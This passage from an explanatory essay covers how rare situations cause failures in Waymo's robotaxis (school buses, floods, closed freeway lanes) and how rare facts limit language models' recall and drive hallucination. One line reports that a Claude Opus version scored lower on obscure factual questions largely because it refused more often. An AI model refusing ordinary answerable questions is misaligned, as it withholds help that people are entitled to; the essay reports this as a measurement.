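American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then drove on before the arm had gone back in. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo traced this behaviour to two parts of its software. One was a long-standing feature that kept the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users would do, released in August 2025.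 With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and moved off.

Stopped school buses are common, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the fault. It looks more like the faults in Wentworth's imaginary car, where subsystems that work separately go wrong when combined. It also shows a limit of the lookup-table model, in which a learner never gets worse at a case it has mastered.

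Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. By 17 November, the company had updated every affected car so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Such a recall is a legal notice of a safety defect and doesn't require the cars to go to a workshop. Waymo reported no collisions.

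The incidents continued. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in the Austin case describing a car that passed a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta counted six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026).

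Either the update did not fully correct the fault, or other faults lead to the same behaviour. NHTSA intends to find out which. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, which may mean that later changes worked. Judging that would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars have met since then and how often they passed one.

Flooded roads exposed a different weakness. Traffic Technology Today reported that an empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April 2026. On 20 April, another empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its sensors had detected the danger, so the mistake was in how the car responded.

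Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It recalled 3,791 vehicles and was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

### Closed freeway lanes

The most persistent trouble has been on freeways, where Waymo began offering public rides in November 2025. Waymo described the first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Some failed to recognise the construction zone, or gave more weight to avoiding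 other freeway hazards.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. This time, it changed the software to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down when a car might be in one. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. In late July, Holt (2026) reported on the restart in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

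Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes that date from the recall documents. The 9 November incident appears to be the one that California's Department of Motor Vehicles described, in which three Waymos drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

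Rivers reports that a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway, a day after three cars had entered a construction zone. It went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Californian police slow traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights on, which holds cars back while someone clears debris or a crash. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused when he first saw this. He slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer swerving with flashing lights probably didn't want to be overtaken. He handled a new case correctly by using what he knew about people, much as Koopman did with the dog and the leash.

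California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November, it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerns people who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November.

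Waymo's cars were still off freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) noted that experts had expected freeways to be the easiest roads for self-driving cars. Freeways have no crossing traffic and few pedestrians, so common situations there are simpler than in a city. But the cars meet unusual situations at high speed and have little time to respond. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Meanwhile, it plans to keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

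### Patches, better abilities and bans

Waymo's fixes differ in how broadly they are likely to apply. A patch corrects one response, an improved ability should help in situations nobody has listed, and a ban keeps the car out of the problem situation.

| Problem | What Waymo changed | Kind of fix | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, November 2025 | Waiting for the bus took priority over getting out of its way | Mainly a patch | Most of the incidents known to NHTSA came afterwards |
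| Flooded roads, April 2026 | Limits on where and when cars use fast roads | Ban | Permanent remedy still in development in May |
| Freeway construction, April 2026 | Freeway limits, then measures to deal with known closures | Ban, then mostly avoidance | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | Better recognition, new priorities and lower speeds | Attempt at a better ability | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
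| Closed lanes, 6 November 2026 | Less exposure to closed lanes | Avoidance | Three entries on 9 November |
| Closed lanes, mid-November 2026 | No driverless freeway trips | Ban | Still in force on 30 November |

A complete ban works immediately but shrinks the service, while a narrower one depends on knowing where the danger is. The measures after the Phoenix incidents could help with closures Waymo knew about in advance, but crews move cones during the night and the police stop traffic without notice. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman concluded in June that such restrictions are hard to carry out because a company can't track every hazard in real time. He pointed out that Waymo had kept operating after a quick fix for buses, floods and construction zones, and that further problems followed each time.

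Koopman also asked whether these failures are a drawback of end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving decisions. In such a system, engineers may have no separate school-bus rule to correct, and training on new examples can alter other behaviour. He offered no evidence that end-to-end learning was the cause. Waymo attributed the school-bus fault to a conflict between a prediction method and a particular feature.

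The June update was the most serious attempt at a general improvement, but it's difficult to tell how much it achieved without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile may have fallen more than these counts did, because the fleet had grown by the autumn and Waymo had kept its cars off some freeways for part of the spring period. If they drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn period, the rate fell by more than half.

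The 3/n rule can be used to estimate how long a company should wait before trusting such a fix. Eight entries in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If entries happened independently at that rate, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 days to show a tenfold improvement. The wait grows as failures become rarer, so a developer trying to add a nine of reliability also needs about ten times as much driving to confirm it.

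### Why the errors led to so few crashes

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane entries in the autumn. In the school-bus filing, the company noted that a car passing a bus could still detect people and avoid hitting them. Hogan likewise thinks the police roadblock would probably not have ended very badly, because the cars are good enough at avoiding obstacles. A car can brake for a worker without understanding why the worker is in the road, so this ability protects people even when the car has misjudged the wider situation.

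Eleven closed-lane entries without a collision don't show that the errors are harmless. The collision risk could be as high as 24% per entry, because even at that rate, 11 entries would all avoid a collision about 5% of the time. This calculation assumes the entries were independent, which they weren't, so the true upper limit is higher. A worker on foot behind a line of cones also has little protection if the car makes a second mistake.

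Waymo's crash comparison could not have settled the freeway question, because its benchmark covers city streets. When asked whether its cars can handle every challenging situation that people face, Waymo says its crash rates would not be so low if the cars could not handle many of them. That is reasonable, but crash rates could still be low if the cars handled some rare situations badly, especially if the usual result were a traffic violation rather than a crash.

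There is also no good human error rate to compare with most of these errors. People pass stopped school buses too, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before deciding on the December recall. Human drivers also sometimes end up in closed lanes. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take over 800 years to encounter a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles, while a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would encounter it every two weeks. The public would blame all of the fleet's mistakes on the same driver.

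Waymo cites a RAND study to argue for continuing to operate in the meantime. The study found that releasing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument applies to a whole fleet on average, so a regulator can accept it and still close one kind of road to the cars, as California has done.

### Asking for help, stopping, and failing together

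A fallback is a safe action that a system takes when it can't handle a case. Waymo's cars have two main fallbacks, which are asking a person for help and stopping.

A Waymo car in an unusual situation can contact a human agent, who gives it more information about its surroundings. Waymo calls this remote assistance, and says it has been part of the design from the beginning and has helped the service grow safely. With this help, the software doesn't need to solve every rare case alone, but it does need to detect that it is in one. The Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs for closed ramps, so nothing prompted them to request help. As part of the June remedy, Waymo made more remote help available to cars that had already entered a construction zone.

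Remote assistance also relies on cars needing help at different times. If 2,000 cars each asked for help once every ten hours and each request took a minute, the 200 requests an hour would keep three or four people busy, and a staff of 20 could easily handle them. But if a power cut put out the traffic lights and half of the cars asked for help within a few minutes, the same 20 people would need 50 minutes to answer all 1,000 requests.

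In December 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections in San Francisco during a power cut that put out traffic lights across a whole district. The company said afterwards that its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and that they had crossed thousands of them that day. But some cars also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and this fallback led to delays because so many requests came in at once.

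A stopped car is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a freeway another vehicle may run into it, and in a city it can block a fire engine. Waymo's crash figures include cases in which someone hit one of its stopped cars. Developers therefore have to teach a car both when to stop and when to move out of the way. The feature that led Waymos to pass school buses was meant to keep them from blocking other vehicles, so fixing one rare problem helped create another.

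Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. All 13 of the spring entries into construction zones happened on three days, and three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Human drivers differ in experience and attention, so only some of them will misread a closure with confusing signs. In a robotaxi fleet, one misleading row of cones can mislead every car that passes until someone intervenes. Statistically, the 13 entries are closer to three independent events, and a long period without failures may only mean that the fleet hasn't yet reached another confusing site.

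The shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can give every car a correction once they have one that works. Waymo updated its whole fleet for school buses in 12 days and for construction zones in about two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain several thousand human drivers.

Waymo could also stop driving on freeways without closing its business. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Its taxis can usually reach the same destinations on other roads, though more slowly.

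## Collecting and simulating rare driving scenes

Waymo needs examples of unusual closures to train its cars to handle them, but ordinary driving supplies very few. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for scenes that were both unusual and difficult. Automated rules kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

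### What Waymo looked for

The researchers sorted the scenes into eleven categories. If the categories were equally common, a car would have to drive about 34,000 miles to record one mile of a given category.

| Category | Examples of what the search looked for |
|---|---|
| Construction | Closures that change the route, uniformed people directing traffic |
| Intersections | Turns with poor visibility, other drivers breaking the rules, cable cars |
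| Pedestrians | People hidden from view or behaving unexpectedly |
| Cyclists | Groups of cyclists, or one losing control |
| Cut-ins | A vehicle crossing sharply into the car's path |
| Foreign objects | Animals, broken glass, flooded roads |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | Passing a blocked vehicle, merging on a freeway |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | Overtaking on a narrow road, an open car door |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or need cars to pull over |
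| Spotlight | Unusual objects found by searching the logs with Google's Gemini model |
| Others | Anything that fits none of the above |

Most of the rules rely on labels that Waymo's software attached to the logs, so they can miss an object the software misread. Searching with Gemini partly solves this, but someone still has to decide which objects to search for.

The 2025 list includes flooded roads, construction closures and people directing traffic, all of which led to Waymo recalls in 2026. Waymo's researchers had therefore thought of these situations before its cars mishandled them, but knowing that a kind of case exists is only a first step towards handling its many variations.

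### How the researchers score a response

Waymo released 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, about 22 hours in all, for outside researchers to train and test driving models. Earlier tests often measured how far a model's planned path was from the path the car took. But a driver who meets a flock of birds might reasonably brake or steer around it, and these tests penalise whichever response the original driver didn't choose.

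Xu and colleagues had expert raters find the moment in each clip when the car must make a decision. Software proposed up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and the raters chose three, at least one of them good. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency.

A model's plan earns a rated path's score if it stays close to that path. At speeds above about 25 mph, the plan must be within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Outside those limits, the score falls by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the limit. A plan 1.2 metres to the side of a 10-point path after three seconds therefore scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the scores at three and five seconds, and never falls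 below 4.

The published entries described in the paper scored between 7.5 and 8.0. In a separate experiment, training a simple model on the rare clips raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving the model all the cameras and letting it sample several plans raised the score to 7.39. Because the minimum score is 4, a plan that would hit a pedestrian can score the same as one that takes a wrong turn.

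### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that it matters more that safety-critical events are very rare and that driving involves a huge number of variables than what exact shape the tail has. As a result, most of the data contain almost no information about safety-critical events.

To see why, suppose that each training scene pushes one of a network's parameters up or down by 1 unit, and the parameter moves by the average. One scene in a million is critical and always pushes up, while the rest push in random directions. In a million scenes, the critical one contributes a push of 1, but the random pushes typically add up to about 1,000 in one direction or the other. The critical pushes only match the random ones after a trillion scenes, when a million critical scenes have accumulated. If the developer could identify the critical scenes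 and train only on them, a single one would be enough to find the right direction.

Liu and Feng prove more generally that if a fraction ρ of the data is informative, using all the data makes the variance of the estimated push at least 1/ρ times as large as using only the informative part. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives one in a million as an example of ρ.

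The result assumes that pushes from ordinary scenes cancel out and that they are as large as those from critical scenes. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is most plausible at the start of training. Once a network drives well in ordinary traffic, ordinary scenes should change it much less, as happened with common tasks in the wide networks discussed earlier. The real penalty is therefore probably well below a factor of a million, though it could still be large.

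Selecting the critical scenes is also difficult. Crashes alone are not enough, because a network needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. As cars become safer, they produce fewer critical events, which leaves less data for further improvements.

### Making dangerous moments more common

In a simulator, a developer can make dangerous events as common as they like, but changing how often these events occur makes it hard to estimate how often the car would crash in the real world.

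Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car being tested crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is 2 per million encounters. If the simulator makes half of all encounters cut-ins, they are 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash should count as 1/5,000 of a crash.

| | Realistic traffic | Traffic with extra cut-ins |
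|---|---|---|
| Encounters simulated | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/5,000 |
| Estimated crashes per million encounters | 2 | 2 |

Both estimates have a typical error of about 10%, but the second needs only 1/5,000 as many encounters. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The method becomes unreliable when the simulator alters many decisions in one run, because the weights multiply. If each altered decision is equally likely to have a weight of 0.5 or 1.5, the average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs are needed, grows by a quarter with every decision. It roughly doubles after three decisions and reaches almost 5 billion after 100. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) therefore kept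 the changes sparse. It trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and left the rest of the traffic natural. This greatly reduced the number of test miles without biasing the estimate.

The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If real drivers cut in once in 5,000 encounters instead of the assumed once in 10,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running the simulator for longer won't reveal the mistake.

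### Tesla's 10 billion miles

Tesla has much more real driving data than Waymo because its customers use its Full Self-Driving software while watching the road, ready to take over. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity" (Teslarati, *Tesla's Elon Musk*). According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), he was explaining why the chip company NVIDIA was years behind. Tesla had just missed its own target of offering unsupervised driving by the end of 2025.

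Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles on Full Self-Driving (FSD) around May 2026. By late April it was adding about 29 million miles a day, twice as many as at the start of the year, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). Carscoops reported that 3.7 billion of those miles were in cities, and that Tesla still had no unsupervised version for owners. If the daily rate has held steady since, the total is now about 16 billion. In October, Tesla was planning to sell its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, to private buyers before they could use it, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026).

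The worked model of data and failures has no threshold at 10 billion miles. Going from 5 to 10 billion miles reduces the unseen mass by 29% with a = 1, or by 21% with a = 0.5. If 0.03% of Tesla's miles are as useful as the scenes Waymo kept, 10 billion miles contain about 3 million such miles, which Tesla still has to find. Liu and Feng note that Tesla has proposed looking for places where its software would have acted differently from the human driver, but they found no published details.

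Tesla's robotaxi service started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and human supervisors. By August 2026, its Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

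On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total includes supervised driving. A crowd-sourced tracker counts more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida. At the human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison, we would expect about 38 injury crashes in 10 million miles, but only two serious ones. Even if every mile was unsupervised, 10 million miles is too few to judge how often Tesla's cars have serious crashes.

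### Why the smaller fleet is ahead

Waymo has a much larger driverless service than Tesla, despite having far less driving data. Its 271 million driverless miles amount to less than 3% of Tesla's supervised total. In July, Waymo was preparing to remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, according to *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (Holt, 2026).

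Data still matter. In the worked model, 37 times as much data reduces the unseen mass about sixfold with a = 1 and about threefold with a = 0.5. Either gain is less than one nine, and other differences between the companies could easily outweigh it. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, while Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo also has staff who can advise a car remotely, and it started running cars without drivers years before Tesla did.

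The miles also differ in kind. When a Tesla owner takes over, the log doesn't show whether the software would have crashed or recovered. Because the driver is the fallback, supervised driving also gives the software little practice at reaching safety by itself. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo has called the attempt to turn driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

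In *Cybercab Scale-up*, Paxton (2026) sees Tesla as betting that end-to-end learning will let it enter new cities faster than Waymo. As evidence that this might work, he points out that Wayve, which has a similar strategy, drove through 90 cities in 90 days. Such trips test how well a system generalises to new streets, but are far too short to measure its rare failures.

### Turning dashcam clips into training data

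Ordinary dashcams have already filmed many rare events, but they face forwards, and self-driving models usually need views from several cameras. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out how the car moved and then generates the missing side and rear views.

They used the generated views to train Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, and tested it on 53 rare events in a simulator where the model's actions changed what happened next.

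| Training | Driving score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random driving examples added | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random examples and rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random examples and rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |

Generated views worked almost as well as real ones. But most of the improvement over the original model came from the random examples, and the rare events account for a much smaller part of it. The collision figures seem to rest on few cases, since 11.1% is 2 out of 18 and the other percentages fit similar denominators. Even if the true collision rate were about 15%, 18 cases could produce no collisions.

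Adding rare clips from Waymo's dataset raised the score for uncommon vehicles from 0.717 to 0.765 but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. The researchers attribute the drop to the Waymo clips having too few scenes with cones or people directing traffic.

How much a model learns from simulated scenes also depends on the model. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) simulated 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as jaywalking and sudden cut-ins, along with night and rain. With this data, the paths that an older kind of driving model planned in difficult real scenes came only about 1% closer to those of human drivers. A model built on a language model and adapted to tell simulated scenes from real ones improved by 48%.

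### Models that reason about a scene

Another approach is to teach a model why a driver acted, so that it can apply the reason elsewhere. In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of rare scenes, about 105 hours in total, from four American cities. They included a clip only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour. The annotations, which AI drafted and people checked, describe where things are, why the car acted as it did, and what risks the alternatives would have posed.

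The researchers trained versions of one model that differed only in these annotations. On a 100-point planning scale, the version trained without them scored 64.98 and the version with all three kinds scored 73.09. The average distance from the human driver's path fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres.

The models didn't have to write out their reasoning while driving. In a separate comparison, a version that wrote out its reasoning scored 70.23, against 70.91 for one that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 65 mph, a car travels about 44 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. The annotations seem to have helped by improving what the model learned in training, rather than by making it reason step by step while driving.

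These tests mostly used new examples of the kinds of scene found in the training data. Models did worse on a dataset they had not been trained on. A model trained on NAVSIM, a set of more ordinary driving scenes, scored 52.63 on the rare clips, about 12 points below a model trained on those clips without any annotations. A model trained on the rare clips scored 72.73 on NAVSIM, compared with 81.95 for the model trained on NAVSIM. The other road users in the planning test also never reacted to the car.

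### Whether a simulator can produce a case nobody thought of

In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can generate scenes its cars have never recorded. The Waymo World Model adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of video, and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road or make the car drive differently. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo gave no figures for how much the simulator improves its cars' driving.

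An engineer had to think of the elephant before asking the simulator for it. Scenes generated at random would presumably show mostly ordinary traffic, because ordinary scenes dominate the videos that such simulators learn from. A developer could search these for ones on which several copies of the driving model disagree, as Waymo's researchers did with rare objects in real data.

Simulators are better at finding unexpected combinations of known things. In the earlier example with 30 oddities, even a million random situations would miss many of the trios, but a simulator could stage them all in 4,060 runs. Feng and colleagues' trained traffic could likewise produce a sequence of manoeuvres that its designers had not foreseen. Neither method would produce Koopman's dog on a cable leash unless the simulator could represent a leash too thin for a driver to see.

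Developers also need a way to tell when the car has made a mistake. A simulator can detect a collision automatically, even in a scene nobody planned, but someone has to supply a rule or a judgement for cases such as whether the car should have obeyed a person waving it through a red light.

Sometimes driving software fails in a new way in a familiar situation. Waymo's school-bus error, for example, appeared even though its software drives billions of miles in simulation. Rerunning every known scene, with enough variations, on each new version of the software could catch such faults without any new kind of scene.

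Developers still need real driving to find out what a simulator leaves out. They could draw a random sample of rare events from the road and check whether the simulator could have produced each one. If it could have produced all 300 events in a sample, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses less than 1% of rare events, as long as future roads resemble the ones sampled.

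## Rare facts in language models

Facts are easier to count than road scenes. Some language models' training text is public, so researchers can search it for a fact and compare how often the fact appears with how well a model recalls it.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, roughly estimated how many training documents were relevant to each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When they checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

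Accuracy rose steadily with the number of documents that mentioned both names. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents did and over 55% when about 10,000 did, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The model did badly both times on questions that had few.

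Across the BLOOM models, accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on these questions, though their introduction gives 10^15 as an example. Even the smaller figure is over 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, and the models used to fit the line differed in size by a factor of only about 300.

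### Recall as a function of model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The most common topic was climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and the rarest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated checker compared each reference with online databases. The final score, from 0 to 1, also reflected whether the reference was relevant. (Smith co-founded the checking service, so his co-authors tested it against human judgements.)

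The smallest models recalled almost nothing. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book with different publication years. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

The researchers fitted their formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

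score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table applies the formula to the most common topic and the rarest one. Its last two rows go beyond the sizes used in the fit.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
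|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 100 billion | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 1 trillion | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Increasing a model from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adds 0.35 on climate change but only 0.13 on the rare topic. Increasing it from 1 trillion to 10 trillion adds less than 0.1 on climate change and more than 0.3 on the rare topic. So scaling eventually improves results on rare topics, but mostly after there is little left to gain on common ones.

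According to the formula, a topic that is ten times rarer takes about twice as many parameters for the same score. When the score is nearly perfect, cutting the remaining shortfall tenfold takes about 36 times as many parameters, which is between the worked model's factors of 10 for a = 1 and 100 for a = 0.5.

The S-shape can also make a straight-line extrapolation wrong. A line through the rare-topic scores at 10 billion and 100 billion parameters reaches 0.90 at about 36 quadrillion parameters, roughly a thousand times the formula's figure of about 33 trillion. (Smith and colleagues estimate about 50 trillion.) Kandpal and colleagues' estimate may be much too high for the same reason, since BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions was still low.

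The formula explains only about 60% of the variation in scores, and the number of works in a catalogue is an indirect measure of what a model trained on. The rarest topic is also difficult because a model has to name almost a third of the 32 works to list ten references exactly on topic, whereas for climate change it can choose the ten most famous.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rarest topic. Across all 24 topics, however, its scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with the number of works on each topic, because most of its references were correct whatever the topic. At that size, rarity may seriously reduce accuracy only on the very rarest topics.

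### Using obscure facts to measure a model's size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses rare facts to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. The method relies on the idea that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning, so it has to store it. Even if a model can narrow a university's founding date to 500 plausible years, it still has to store about 9 bits to pick the right one.

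Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Across 93 open models, average accuracy followed a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 24 + 15.9 log₁₀ N

N is the number of parameters in billions. Li reports the slope, and his published size estimates imply the constant of 24. A model with 100 billion parameters should therefore get about 56% of the questions right, and one with a trillion about 72%. These figures are averages across tiers, and accuracy differs greatly from one tier to another.

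| Tier | Reference model that answers these questions, when the previous one can't | Points gained from a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | None | 2.2 |

Most models can already recall the facts in the first tier, and most are too small to recall those in the last two. A tenfold increase in size therefore helps most with the facts in between, as it does on Smith and colleagues' curve.

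Much of the slope comes from how Li sorted the questions. A model that followed the tiers perfectly would gain four of the seven tiers between the reference models with 0.5 billion and 1 trillion parameters. That is 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in parameters, or about 17 points per tenfold increase. Models from 19 developers all fell close to the same line, which is more informative than the slope.

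Newer models were not noticeably more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had improved as fast as performance on reasoning benchmarks, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but seem to have done little to increase the number of obscure facts they can hold. Li's data can't show whether OpenAI's recent acceleration in pretraining has changed this.

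GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Li's main comparison, 83.4%. It answered 72% of the sixth-tier questions correctly, and leading models got 22–28% of the seventh-tier questions right, partly by lucky guessing. Scores also depend on how often a model refuses to answer. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes largely to more frequent refusals.

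A model may also store a fact but fail to produce it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was right on 16.5% of the sixth tier when it answered directly and 46.4% when it reasoned first. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, point out that models usually choose each word from a shortlist of the most probable ones, and that shortlist can leave out the correct word for a rare fact.

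### Why models make up facts they have seen once or never

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) connects the rate of false statements to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. That share is the Good-Turing estimate of the total probability of facts missing from the data.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about 20% of any further birthday statements will be about people whose birthday isn't in the training text at all. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, reproduces this mix, so about 20% of the birthdays it generates are also absent from the training text. It has no information about these dates, and with 365 to choose from, it gets nearly all of them wrong.

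The argument applies only to calibrated models, whose probabilities for statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in real text. Training pushes base models towards calibration, because a model whose probabilities are systematically too high or too low could predict text better by rescaling them.

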